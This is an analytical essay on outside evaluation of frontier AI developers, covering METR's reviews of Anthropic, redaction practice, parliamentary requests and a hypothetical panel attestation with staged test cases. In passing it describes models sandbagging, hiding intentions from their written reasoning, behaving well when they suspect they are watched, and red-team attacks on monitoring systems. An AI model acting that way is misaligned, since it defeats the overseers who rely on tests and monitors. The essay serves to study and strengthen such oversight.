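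METR also disclosed how much the report and its own review had changed, including counts of issues that an auditor's clean report does not give. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The final version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems.

### A checklist with private answers

METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, which it calls an assurance checklist. METR had used a similar checklist with OpenAI when evaluating GPT-5. Many of the items are negative assurances from the company to the evaluator. In one, Anthropic would confirm that it knew of nothing else about the model that researchers would consider essential for judging its dangerous capabilities. In another, it would confirm that it had never observed the model deliberately underperforming in tests, at any point in training.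 For that item, Anthropic would also say whether it had run monitoring that should have caught such behaviour, so the answer covers its ability to detect the behaviour as well as what it observed.

METR published the checklist's questions but could not publish Anthropic's answers. It could say that Anthropic had completed the checklist, but that alone is about as informative as the Belgian authority's "all necessary verifications", because a company could complete the checklist while refusing to confirm any item on it. Readers have to trust that METR took any bad answers into account.

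One answer did become public in outline. Developers read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, partly to look for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises the model for writing down such intentions, the model may learn to leave them out and still act on them. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on this reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

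Anthropic seems to have reported what it knew at the time, so its first answer was not necessarily dishonest. METR got a better answer by making the company check.

METR tried to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic openly called for volunteers on its internal messaging system, and METR could contact those volunteers and other employees privately. METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published, and it noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is weak evidence, but the method is promising. METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the company's answers, which would give many more people the chance to spot a false one.

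### What a missing review could mean

A nondisclosure agreement required METR to submit its 2025 review to Anthropic before publication. Anthropic made no changes, and METR says the process did not affect its conclusions or tone. But METR had only an informal understanding that Anthropic would check for confidential information and not try to approve the conclusions.

A company with a firm veto could block a critical review entirely. Readers would be much better off if the evaluator could at least announce that a review was under way. Suppose evaluators review 100 of 1,000 AI models, a fifth of all the models have a serious problem, and the evaluators always find it. The companies veto 15 of the 20 critical reviews, and 4 of the 80 favourable ones go unpublished for innocent reasons.

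If readers don't know which models the evaluators examined, they see only 919 models without a published review. Of these, 195 (21%) have a problem, barely above the 20% readers would have assumed anyway. If the evaluators are allowed to announce each review when it begins, readers can identify the 19 models whose reviews were started but never published. Of those, 15 (79%) have a problem. A company that expects readers to reason this way also has less to gain from using its veto.

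The evaluator needs this permission before anyone knows the result, since otherwise the company could refuse it whenever the findings looked bad. An expected publication date would help too, because review times vary so much that readers without a date cannot tell a suppressed review from a slow one. METR's 2025 review took about ten weeks from the day Anthropic shared a draft, while its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, came out nine days after Anthropic shared the version it covers.

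### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. In May, METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. With only that evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including its own test results and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

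Reporting only that METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk is low leaves out whether Anthropic had shown it to be low. That question is about the company's methods rather than the model, and it matters more for the next model, for which reassuring outside evidence may not exist yet.

One of METR's complaints was that Anthropic, in summarising a survey of employees about how they used the model, counted one missing response as negative. With a small sample, one such mistake can matter.

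METR published two versions of its review, one of the report as it first received it and one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report contained no specific redactions on which Anthropic wanted comment. But the report relied substantially on evidence it did not include, such as internal tests and the full survey results, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this out. A report with no redactions can therefore still withhold a great deal, and a redaction summary that covers only deleted text will miss information the company never included.

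METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, dated 20 October 2026, is more critical. It concerns the danger that models pursue aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models were not capable enough and less because of safeguards or training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods in use would detect a higher risk.

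An accountant with similar doubts could hardly give even limited assurance. METR's agreement is a judgement about the limits of Anthropic's models, so it will become less reassuring as Anthropic builds more capable ones.

METR added that some examples missing from the public version had led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is unusually helpful because readers learn which way to correct their estimates without seeing the examples.

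METR's *Updates* list two three-week exercises in 2026 that also tested such monitoring directly. In the first, a METR staff member attacked part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents. In the second, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. Such exercises may be the best way for outsiders to estimate the detection power of a company's monitoring.

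### The assessment of November 2026

METR's most heavily redacted study of Anthropic is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR wanted to know whether AI was speeding up the development of better AI, and by how much. If each model helps build the next one, progress could become too fast for anyone outside the company to check.

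METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens (the units by which companies meter use of their models), which METR used mostly for data analysis.

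*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage of METR's report that describes the access Anthropic gave it as unprecedented. Anthropic provided data on each stage of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models, its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up the work, and forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask for or receive permission to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on the company's records and on what employees said.

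Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on clearly specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but was very unsure of this.

Readers can examine part of the evidence. Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. On these figures alone, a sceptic could defend a much smaller acceleration than METR's headline of "about twice", so METR's case seems to depend a good deal on the evidence that readers cannot examine.

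According to METR's redaction summary, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the removed material. METR reports that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions.

METR also provides a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The table and notes in the text together cover every redaction that mattered to the conclusions. This is more useful than a general warning because readers can see which conclusions have had supporting evidence redacted. But METR says that some of the redactions are hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

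The four tests from 2025 show how much had changed in a year.

| Test | Sabotage review, October 2025 | Acceleration assessment, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Small cuts, each marked in the text | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |
| Justification | METR agreed that the information was sensitive | METR quoted Anthropic's reason but, according to Brinsa, did not endorse it |
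| Balance | Reasonable | Readers must rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal" |
| Materiality | A computing estimate and some details of Opus 4.1 mattered | Many of the cuts mattered, and METR described them in a table and in the text |

Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is partly commercial, but it also concerns safety. If the danger is that AI development is moving too fast, publishing what made one company faster could add to it. The argument is stronger for technical methods than for measurements, because a rival learns little from hearing that a figure rose by half unless the figure shows which method to copy.

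Mowshowitz particularly regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration. He summarises METR's finding as no observed bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is a "we looked and found none" claim, although finding none is alarming here rather than reassuring. Without the analysis, readers cannot judge how thoroughly METR looked.

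METR's main finding is not reassuring, and Anthropic does not seem to have suppressed it. This is weaker evidence of METR's independence than it may appear, because the finding fit what Anthropic was already saying. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down, partly because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI.

A companion review published the same day is a better test, because it contains criticism that a company would have more reason to suppress and Anthropic did not block it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

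Brinsa gives an example of what METR could learn from the private version of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, and added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public sentence may well have been true, but it suggested a comfortable margin that the private figures did not support.

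### The British Parliament asks for the full text

On 27 November 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic asking for the complete assessment. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Byrne gave the company until 4 December to provide it or explain each cut.

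Anthropic refused on the last day. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, gives one general reason for all the redactions in her letter *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*: the information was commercially very sensitive and could accelerate other developers. She says Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions. She also accepts that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work", and calls this a trade-off the company continues to assess.

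Byrne wrote back the same day. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), he asks for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argues that commercial sensitivity may justify not publishing material, but does not prevent a company from showing it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He adds that Anthropic's reasoning reinforces concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

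Byrne is right to distinguish publication from confidential disclosure. White's letter gives a reason to keep the evidence from rivals, but none to keep it from the committee. Anthropic had already shown the same material to METR, so it cannot object to every outside reader. It may fear a leak like the one in the Contrave trial, and each additional reader makes a leak more likely.

A confidential copy might still help the public less than Byrne hopes. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Without its own experts, the committee could usefully check that the evidence exists and that METR described it fairly, but it could not reach a separate view on how fast AI is advancing.

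### Who may cut, delay or block a report

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, which will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to those reports but cannot veto them. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. Its other evaluators get less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

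METR had set out its own policy on working with AI companies a day earlier. It cites this policy as the basis for its right to disclose whether a company redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with the outside groups Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

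| Arrangement | What the company may do | What protects the evaluator's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR, sabotage review of 2025 | Check the text before publication | An informal understanding that the check is only for leaks, and permission to comment on the cuts |
| Anthropic and METR, assessment of November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | METR controls the conclusions and may disclose that redactions occurred and whether they mattered |
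| Anthropic's embedded METR team, from October 2026 | Require narrow redactions | Anthropic has no veto |
| OpenAI's four embedded assessors, from November 2026 | Redact confidential information and request delays | The assessors publish independently |

A ban on vetoes gives limited protection if the company can redact freely. Nobody blocked the November assessment, yet most of the best evidence is missing from it. Allowing only "narrow" redactions should be better than letting the company remove any non-public information, but how much better will depend on who decides what counts as narrow. METR's right to disclose redactions is useful in either case, because readers at least know when to discount a conclusion.

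Delays matter more in AI than in most fields that use clean statements. METR's review of the models that Anthropic had in July came out almost four months later. If Anthropic really is improving its models twice as fast as before, it made more than seven months of progress at the old rate in that time. Even a review with nothing cut is mostly of historical interest if the company has moved on to a better model by the time it comes out.

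An agreed scope can also keep a subject out of a report without any redaction. If it excludes a company's training methods, for example, the assessor will have nothing on them for the company to remove. It therefore helps to read the scope before the redaction summary.

### Relying on the evaluator's word and the company's goodwill

The obvious criticism of these reports is that the public has to take the evaluator's word for what the evidence shows. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, shares this worry. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and companies do not make standardised claims that an outsider could cleanly verify or falsify. Cotra concludes that nobody can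 develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement.

Company auditors also ask for trust in work that readers cannot see, but they follow public standards and undergo inspections. An evaluator of AI risk has to decide what to measure as well as what the result means. Keeping the evidence secret does more harm here than in accounting because other researchers cannot try a different method on the same data.

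METR largely concedes the point and tries to limit the damage with its table of redacted evidence. In a post that Brinsa quotes from the Associated Press, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other laboratories how to go faster. In its October post, Anthropic argues more generally that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and share "reasoned conclusions" about it. This is better than publishing nothing, but it does not answer Cotra's objection to relying on conclusions that nobody else can test.

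Critics also worry that evaluators depend on the goodwill of the companies they assess. Anthropic decides whom to invite and how much each evaluator may see. The METR team evaluating Anthropic has company hardware and a place to work on site, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). An evaluator that published something the company hated might not be invited back, and it would know this while writing.

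METR protects its independence mainly through rules about money. It is funded by donations and has never accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, and promises to disclose any conflict of interest that it cannot remove. It does accept a significant amount of free tokens, which it uses for research as well as evaluations. Anthropic likewise says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially. These rules address the conflict of interest that pollution auditors in Gujarat had because their clients paid them, but not METR's dependence on AI companies for access, which it cannot buy elsewhere.

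In the May 2026 review, METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and within months Anthropic gave METR more access than it had ever had. This is the best evidence that Anthropic tolerates criticism, but it covers only one company and one evaluator, and outsiders would seldom hear about an evaluator that softened its wording to keep its role.

Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions, but he thinks the assessment was worth having despite them and praises Anthropic for allowing it. He also supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena the company. A subpoena would not depend on a company's goodwill, and it could reach companies that have never invited an evaluator. But it might also make companies more careful about what they write down or show to outsiders, so the records legislators obtained could contain less information.

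## Could an AI oversight panel issue a standing attestation?

METR publishes its reviews of Anthropic when they are ready, so readers cannot treat a missing one as a warning. A standing panel could instead commit to fixed dates and publish a short attestation on each, much as the Qubes team does with its canary. Its members would work under a confidentiality agreement with the company. On 15 April 2027, such a panel might publish this about an imaginary developer:

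> From 1 January to 31 March 2027, we found no case in which Model A or Model B (versions listed in the annex) tried to bypass the Company's security controls during internal use. We searched the records of all internal sessions and interviewed 12 employees. The Company refused us access to training data. A separate team hid 40 staged cases in the records, and we found 24. We could miss a model that behaves well when it suspects it is being watched. The Company removed two passages from our full report, and neither affects this conclusion. One of our five members dissents because staged cases may be easier to find than real ones. This attestation expires on 15 July 2027, or earlier if either model changes materially.

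### The specimen, clause by clause

The claim is narrow on purpose. An attempt to bypass security controls usually leaves traces, so a second reviewer with the same records could check the panel's work. A claim that the models are "safe" would be closer to what readers want to know, but nobody could say exactly what would make it false.

The annex lists exact versions because a developer runs many models at once. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading developers, warns of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor clears the best-behaved system and misses a riskier one elsewhere in the company. The annex should therefore also list the models in internal use that the panel did not examine. If a model's name is secret, the company can instead list a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from the model's files. The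 hash reveals nothing useful to a rival, but lets the panel prove later which model it examined.

The panel did not see the training data but judged that this made no difference because attempts to bypass controls would show up in the session records. If the company had withheld one research team's sessions, the panel would have had to name that team as an exception. The panel also has to trust the company's claim that "all internal sessions" means all of them.

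The staged cases give readers an estimate of the panel's detection power, which almost no other clean statement provides. The panel found 24 of 40, or 60%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 74%. The 60% does not account for the blind spot described in the next sentence, because the staged cases test the panel's reading of the records and not the models' behaviour.

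The redaction summary follows METR's practice. The company may cut the full report for confidentiality, but not the attestation itself.

Clean statements rarely include a dissent. But if members can't publish one, all five have to agree on the wording, and the easiest way to do that is to be vague. Here, the dissenter gives a reason that readers can weigh without learning any secret.

On 15 July, the evidence will be 106 days old, within the 135-day limit for US comfort letters. But AI models change much faster than company accounts, so the attestation also lapses on any material change.

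### Four outcomes and a calendar

The panel and the company should agree on the possible outcomes before the panel sees anything, so that neither can negotiate the wording of a result it already knows.

| Outcome | When the panel chooses it | What readers see |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | It found no case, and no gap in the evidence affects the claim | The specimen text |
| Qualified | It found a contained problem, or a contained part of the evidence is missing | The same text with a named exception |
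| Unable to conclude | The missing evidence could hide a problem anywhere within the scope | A notice of what was missing and why |
| Not issued | The claim is false as a whole, or somebody prevented publication | A one-line notice, or nothing at all |

An auditor who found the claim false would publish an adverse conclusion and explain it. Few developers would agree to that in advance, because an account of how a model got past their controls could help attackers. The panel can instead mark the attestation "not issued", which warns readers without describing the problem, but readers cannot tell whether the panel found something serious or had a dispute with the company.

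When the panel cannot reach a conclusion, it should say whether the company withheld the evidence. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason, as auditing standards already provide.

The panel would publish one of the four outcomes on 15 January, April, July and October. As with warrant canaries, a missing attestation is informative only if the panel is punctual. Suppose that 5% of quarters contain a serious problem, and that the panel finds 60% of these problems and then issues nothing. If it also misses 2% of its other deadlines for innocent reasons, a missing attestation means a 62% chance of a problem. If it misses 20% of them, the chance is only 15%. A rule for announcing delays would help and take almost no effort.

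### Weak tests

The most serious threat to the design is a panel that publishes on time, in good faith, after a search that could not have found much. Readers would notice a missing attestation if they were watching the calendar, but they cannot see a weak test. Starting from a 5% chance of a problem, and ignoring suppression and false alarms, a clean statement has these effects:

| Detection power | Chance of a problem after a clean statement |
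|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 60% | 2.1% |
| 30% | 3.6% |
| 20% | 4.0% |

The dissent in the specimen is therefore more important than it may appear. If the panel finds 60% of staged cases but only 20% of real ones, readers who trust the published figure will put the risk at 2.1% when they should put it at 4.0%. The uncertainty from having only 40 staged cases is smaller, with estimates ranging from about 1.4% to 2.8%. So the panel would gain more by making the cases realistic than by adding more of them. It could ask a hostile team to write them. METR and Redwood Research staff ran a different kind of adversarial test when they attacked the monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI.

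An AI model may notice that it is being examined, a problem that auditors of accounts do not face. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, reports that one recent model considered in nearly every case that it might be under test. A model can consider this without changing its behaviour, but if suspicion led it to behave well in half the situations where it would otherwise have misbehaved, a detection power of 60% would fall to 30%.

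The imaginary panel searches records of ordinary work instead of running its own tests, mainly because a model doing a routine coding job presumably has less reason to suspect that it is being tested. It may still suspect that it is being monitored.

### Grading the work behind the statement

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how thoroughly an auditor looked. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that the proposal was released alongside the launch of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent safety audits.

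| Level | Work | Example of a conclusion | What can still escape | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks or a few months on one system | No evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to draw out, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months, with internal documents and interviews across the company | The auditor reproduced the company's tests, and the company followed its release rules | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
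| 3, high | Several years, with full access and continuous monitoring | No undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous checks by several teams, with tamper-evident records | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

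Only the first example is negative assurance. At the higher levels, the auditor makes positive claims about what the company did, much as accountants do when they move from limited to reasonable assurance. Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they thought Level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and Level 4 by late 2027, but only with heavy investment soon.

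The imaginary panel would be at about Level 2. It has interviews and internal records, but it assumes the company is not actively deceiving it. Putting the level in the attestation would warn readers about that assumption, which the specimen does not state.

An assurance level can't replace the figure from the staged cases, since two Level 2 reviews might differ greatly in detection power. Readers may also struggle with the scale. The MBA students who read about a company's water savings saw too little difference between two levels of assurance, and there is no obvious reason why people would distinguish four any better.

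Writing for an AI audit firm, Brown (2026) argues in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* that existing assurance frameworks are good enough and that AI needs the right content to put into them. The specimen partly supports this view, because its outcomes come almost unchanged from accounting. But the content most lacking is a method for estimating how often a reviewer would catch a misbehaving model, and accountants have no ready-made one.

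### What a cryptographic attestation can prove

Engineers use the word "attestation" for something different, a digital signature from a computer chip that shows which program it ran. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that applies this to AI safety tests. It works in three steps:

1. The developer encrypts its model, and the auditor encrypts the test questions and code. Both load them into a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot read.
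2. The processor runs the test and signs a record that ties the hashes of the model, the code and the questions to the result. The record goes into a public log.
3. A user who later talks to the model in another sealed environment receives a signature showing that the reply came from the model with that result.

This would solve some of the panel's problems. The developer could not swap in a better-behaved model for the test, and neither side would have to show its secrets to the other. A user could also tell whether the model had changed since the audit, instead of relying on the developer to announce it.

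The signature proves that a particular computation ran and gave a particular result, but not that the model has no problem. If the test catches only 20% of dangerous models, a signed pass lowers the 5% risk only to 4.0%. The signature also covers only the models that the developer submitted, so it offers no protection against portfolio blindness.

Another gap is that the prototype can prove a compressed model came from the original, but not that the two behave alike. Schnabl and colleagues had to compress their test model, a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, to fit it into the sealed environment. The compressed version scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, and the uncompressed one scored 58.9% on an ordinary graphics chip, though the two setups also differed in other ways.

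Cost and speed are further obstacles, at least for now. The sealed version cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on the graphics chip, and ran about a hundred times slower. Schnabl and colleagues expect newer chips to cut the overhead to perhaps five times. Everyone must also trust the chip's maker. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the British institute have tried a similar approach with the nonprofit OpenMined, but only on small systems that were not in production.

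### The silence of former OpenAI staff

Panel members must be free to report whatever the panel finds. In 2024, outsiders tried to learn whether former OpenAI employees had that freedom.

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a pseudonymous post by aysja (2024), reports that since at least 2017 OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing shares often worth millions of dollars. The agreement also forbade staff who signed to reveal that it existed, so outsiders could easily mistake their silence for a lack of complaints.

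By 30 May, when the post appeared, the agreements had become public and OpenAI had begun releasing people from them. aysja invited former staff to say, in a comment or by email, if they were not bound, and kept a public list. More than 500 people might have signed. The post lists only five who had publicly reported their release, and seven who reported that the terms had never applied to them.

aysja was especially concerned about former staff who now worked on AI policy or safety evaluations. Two of METR's leaders had been on the list. One replied that OpenAI had recently released her, and the other that he had never signed.

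The silence of the other former employees showed very little. Kelsey Piper, the journalist who had broken the story, said that OpenAI had withdrawn the agreement widely and that most people released from it had made no immediate public comment. About half a dozen former employees Piper had spoken to beforehand all later reported being released. Another former employee, who had asked OpenAI's permission before speaking, said the release seemed to lift the ban on criticism but not the ban on mentioning the agreement.

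Suppose 50 of the 500 were still bound. If 5% of the 450 who were free to speak did so, a silent person would have a 10.5% chance of being bound, hardly more than the 10% a reader would already have assumed. If 90% of them spoke up, the chance would be 53%. A canary of this kind therefore works only if nearly everyone who is free to speak does so, and an appeal to hundreds of busy people after a scandal is unlikely to achieve that.

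An AI oversight panel could issue a standing attestation. Its five members could each declare on the day of their appointment that no agreement with the company limits their criticism, and repeat the declaration with every attestation. With only five names and a fixed date, readers would notice a missing declaration.

### Would a canary hold under a private contract?

Commenters on aysja's post also discussed whether a company could defeat such a canary by contract. One, who was not a lawyer, pointed out that canaries rely on the US government having much less power to compel speech than to forbid it, and doubted that private contracts are limited in the same way. The First Amendment restrains the government, and people are often paid to say things. If the commenter is right, a developer could have the panel promise to keep publishing its clean statement whatever it found.

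The same commenter replied that a court might refuse to enforce a promise to publish a known falsehood, on grounds of public policy or because the term was grossly unfair. The commenter also found it hard to imagine the company suing somebody for refusing to publish a false statement, and said a lawsuit would draw attention to what the company wanted to hide. But the commenter conceded that companies could write future agreements with canaries in mind.

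That concession seems decisive, because a company could silence the panel without making it lie. The contract could forbid any statement from which readers might infer what the panel found, as Australia did for journalist information warrants, and a court would have much less reason to object to agreed silence. A canary would therefore probably be possible only if the contract were carelessly written.

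The panel also needs a canary less than an internet company does, because it can negotiate its terms before it learns any secrets, while the recipient of a gag order cannot. It should ask the AI company for an explicit right to publish one of the four outcomes on each date, and for a promise not to treat "not issued" as a breach of confidence. A refusal would give the panel useful information before anyone relies on its name.

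### Quiet exits, leaks and changed models

A company that expects a bad result may prefer to end the arrangement. If it can do so without notice, the last clean attestation will stay on its website until it expires, and few people will notice that no other has followed. A six-month notice period would force at least one more publication date, and the panel should have the right to announce who ended the arrangement and when. Insurers and large customers would help by requiring a current attestation in their contracts, because somebody would then be checking the date.

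Brundage and colleagues note that rules in other fields typically treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the auditor's annual fees. A panel set up for one developer would get all its fees from that developer. Brundage and colleagues want companies to stop paying their auditors directly, and require this at Level 3. Fixed terms would also help, since a company could not drop a member for dissenting. Dependence on access is harder to fix. The company would still control what the panel sees from day to day, and a panel that is "unable to conclude" every quarter will not last long.

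One panel could serve several developers and depend less on each, but it would also know secrets that each wants to keep from the others. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this concern about shared auditors. They suggest methods used in company mergers, such as keeping the material on monitored devices at the company's offices and showing the most sensitive parts to only some of the team. The attestation itself reveals almost nothing to rivals, so the risk comes from the people involved and the full report.

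Even a good attestation may go out of date as AI systems change. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because a company may give a model new tools or relax a filter without changing the model itself. If new problems arise at a rate of 5% a quarter, a review that has a detection power of 60% and finds nothing leaves a 2.1% chance of a problem in the period examined. By the day the attestation expires, the chance of a problem in that period or since is about 8%. Most of that risk comes from the time after the review, so a better search would barely reduce it.

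Making the attestation expire automatically after a material change addresses this directly, but Brundage and colleagues admit that nobody has agreed on what counts as material for AI. The panel and the company would need their own list, which might include new model weights, wider permissions and the removal of a monitor. If a developer made such changes every two weeks, it would rarely have a valid attestation. The panel could then attest to something that changes less often, such as whether the company followed its release rules each time.

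### What the law requires or permits evaluators to state

European law mainly addresses evaluators' access to AI models. According to Fortune, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out one way to comply with the AI Act, expects developers of models that could pose "systemic risks" to give external evaluators free access for testing. The Act also requires a conformity assessment for AI in high-risk uses such as lending and medical care. Some people read these rules as implying a need for independent auditors. But a duty to let evaluators test a model does not by itself create a standing attestation or set its wording.

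In July 2026, the law firm Paul Weiss found that the United States had no overarching set of federal rules, only a patchwork of executive orders and directives. Brundage and colleagues say existing laws generally require developers to have safety policies but set few standards for what those policies must achieve.

Most of what an evaluator may publish therefore depends on contracts. Developers usually negotiate these one by one under strict confidentiality, and sometimes nobody discloses who the evaluator was. Under a voluntary standard called AEF-1, evaluators should state who they are, what they examined, and any limits on their access and on what they can publish. The specimen would need an extra sentence to meet the requirement on publication limits.

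Evaluators also risk a lawsuit if a company's share price falls after they publish an honest finding. Brundage and colleagues recommend a legal "safe harbor" for those who follow good practice, and point out that even without a law, developers could promise not to retaliate.

A legislature could require developers to publish attestations, but some would challenge the requirement in court. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against a law that requires only high-level summaries of training data. xAI argues that the law forces it to speak and to give up trade secrets. A law that only cancelled contract terms forbidding evaluators to report an agreed outcome would probably be easier to defend, because it would not force anyone to speak.

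### Canaries about government orders to AI developers

A panel's contract cannot protect the panel or the company from a secret order by the state. An AI developer could receive at least two kinds of order. It could be told to hand over data about users, as any internet company could, or it could receive an order about the model itself, such as to change it, delay it or hand it over.

No leading AI developer appears to publish a canary about either. For user data, they report demands in the official bands instead. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* gives "0-249" national security demands for the second half of 2025. Anthropic's *Government Requests Report* gives "0-99" for 2024, under the option that requires a year's delay. If EFF's reading of the bands is right, both companies have received at least one demand, and it is too late for either company to start a canary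 that covers all such demands.

The bands can also hide a trend. Ordinary requests to OpenAI for data other than conversation content rose from 224 in the second half of 2025 to 620 in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. If secret demands had risen about as fast, say from 80 to 220, the published band would have been "0-249" both times.

One user of the AI service Venice filed a feature request asking the company to publish a warrant canary, and included a draft written by the chatbot DeepSeek. The draft covers secret demands, "backdoors" and data retention in a single statement, so it has the same weakness as Riseup's original canary.

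Orders about models became a practical concern in June 2026. According to HSF Kramer, the US Commerce Department used its export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals, so it shut off access worldwide until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. That shutdown was visible without a canary. An order to weaken a safeguard or delay an unannounced model would be far less visible, and HSF Kramer expects the department may make more use of informal letters to single companies. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes decisions about who may use these models as moving out of open politics and into national security.

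A developer that has received no secret government order could publish this statement: "No government has secretly required us to change, delay, withhold or hand over a model." It would raise the same unsettled questions about compelled speech as any US canary. The word "required" would also leave a large gap, because a company could give in to a confidential request and still truthfully keep publishing the statement. The US scheme for showing new models to the government before release is voluntary, though HSF Kramer questions how voluntary it is when the alternative may be export controls. "Required or asked" would be better wording, but a developer that talks to officials every week might have to withdraw the statement almost at once.

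State secrecy rules could also bind the panel. Brundage and colleagues expect that Level 4 audits may need people with security clearances. A cleared member who learned of a classified project could not mention it, and even adding an exception to the attestation might reveal it. Like an agency that neither confirms nor denies, the panel should therefore state in every attestation, starting with the first, that classified government work is excluded, and use the same words for every company. Readers would then know that a clean statement did not cover such work, without learning whether any existed.
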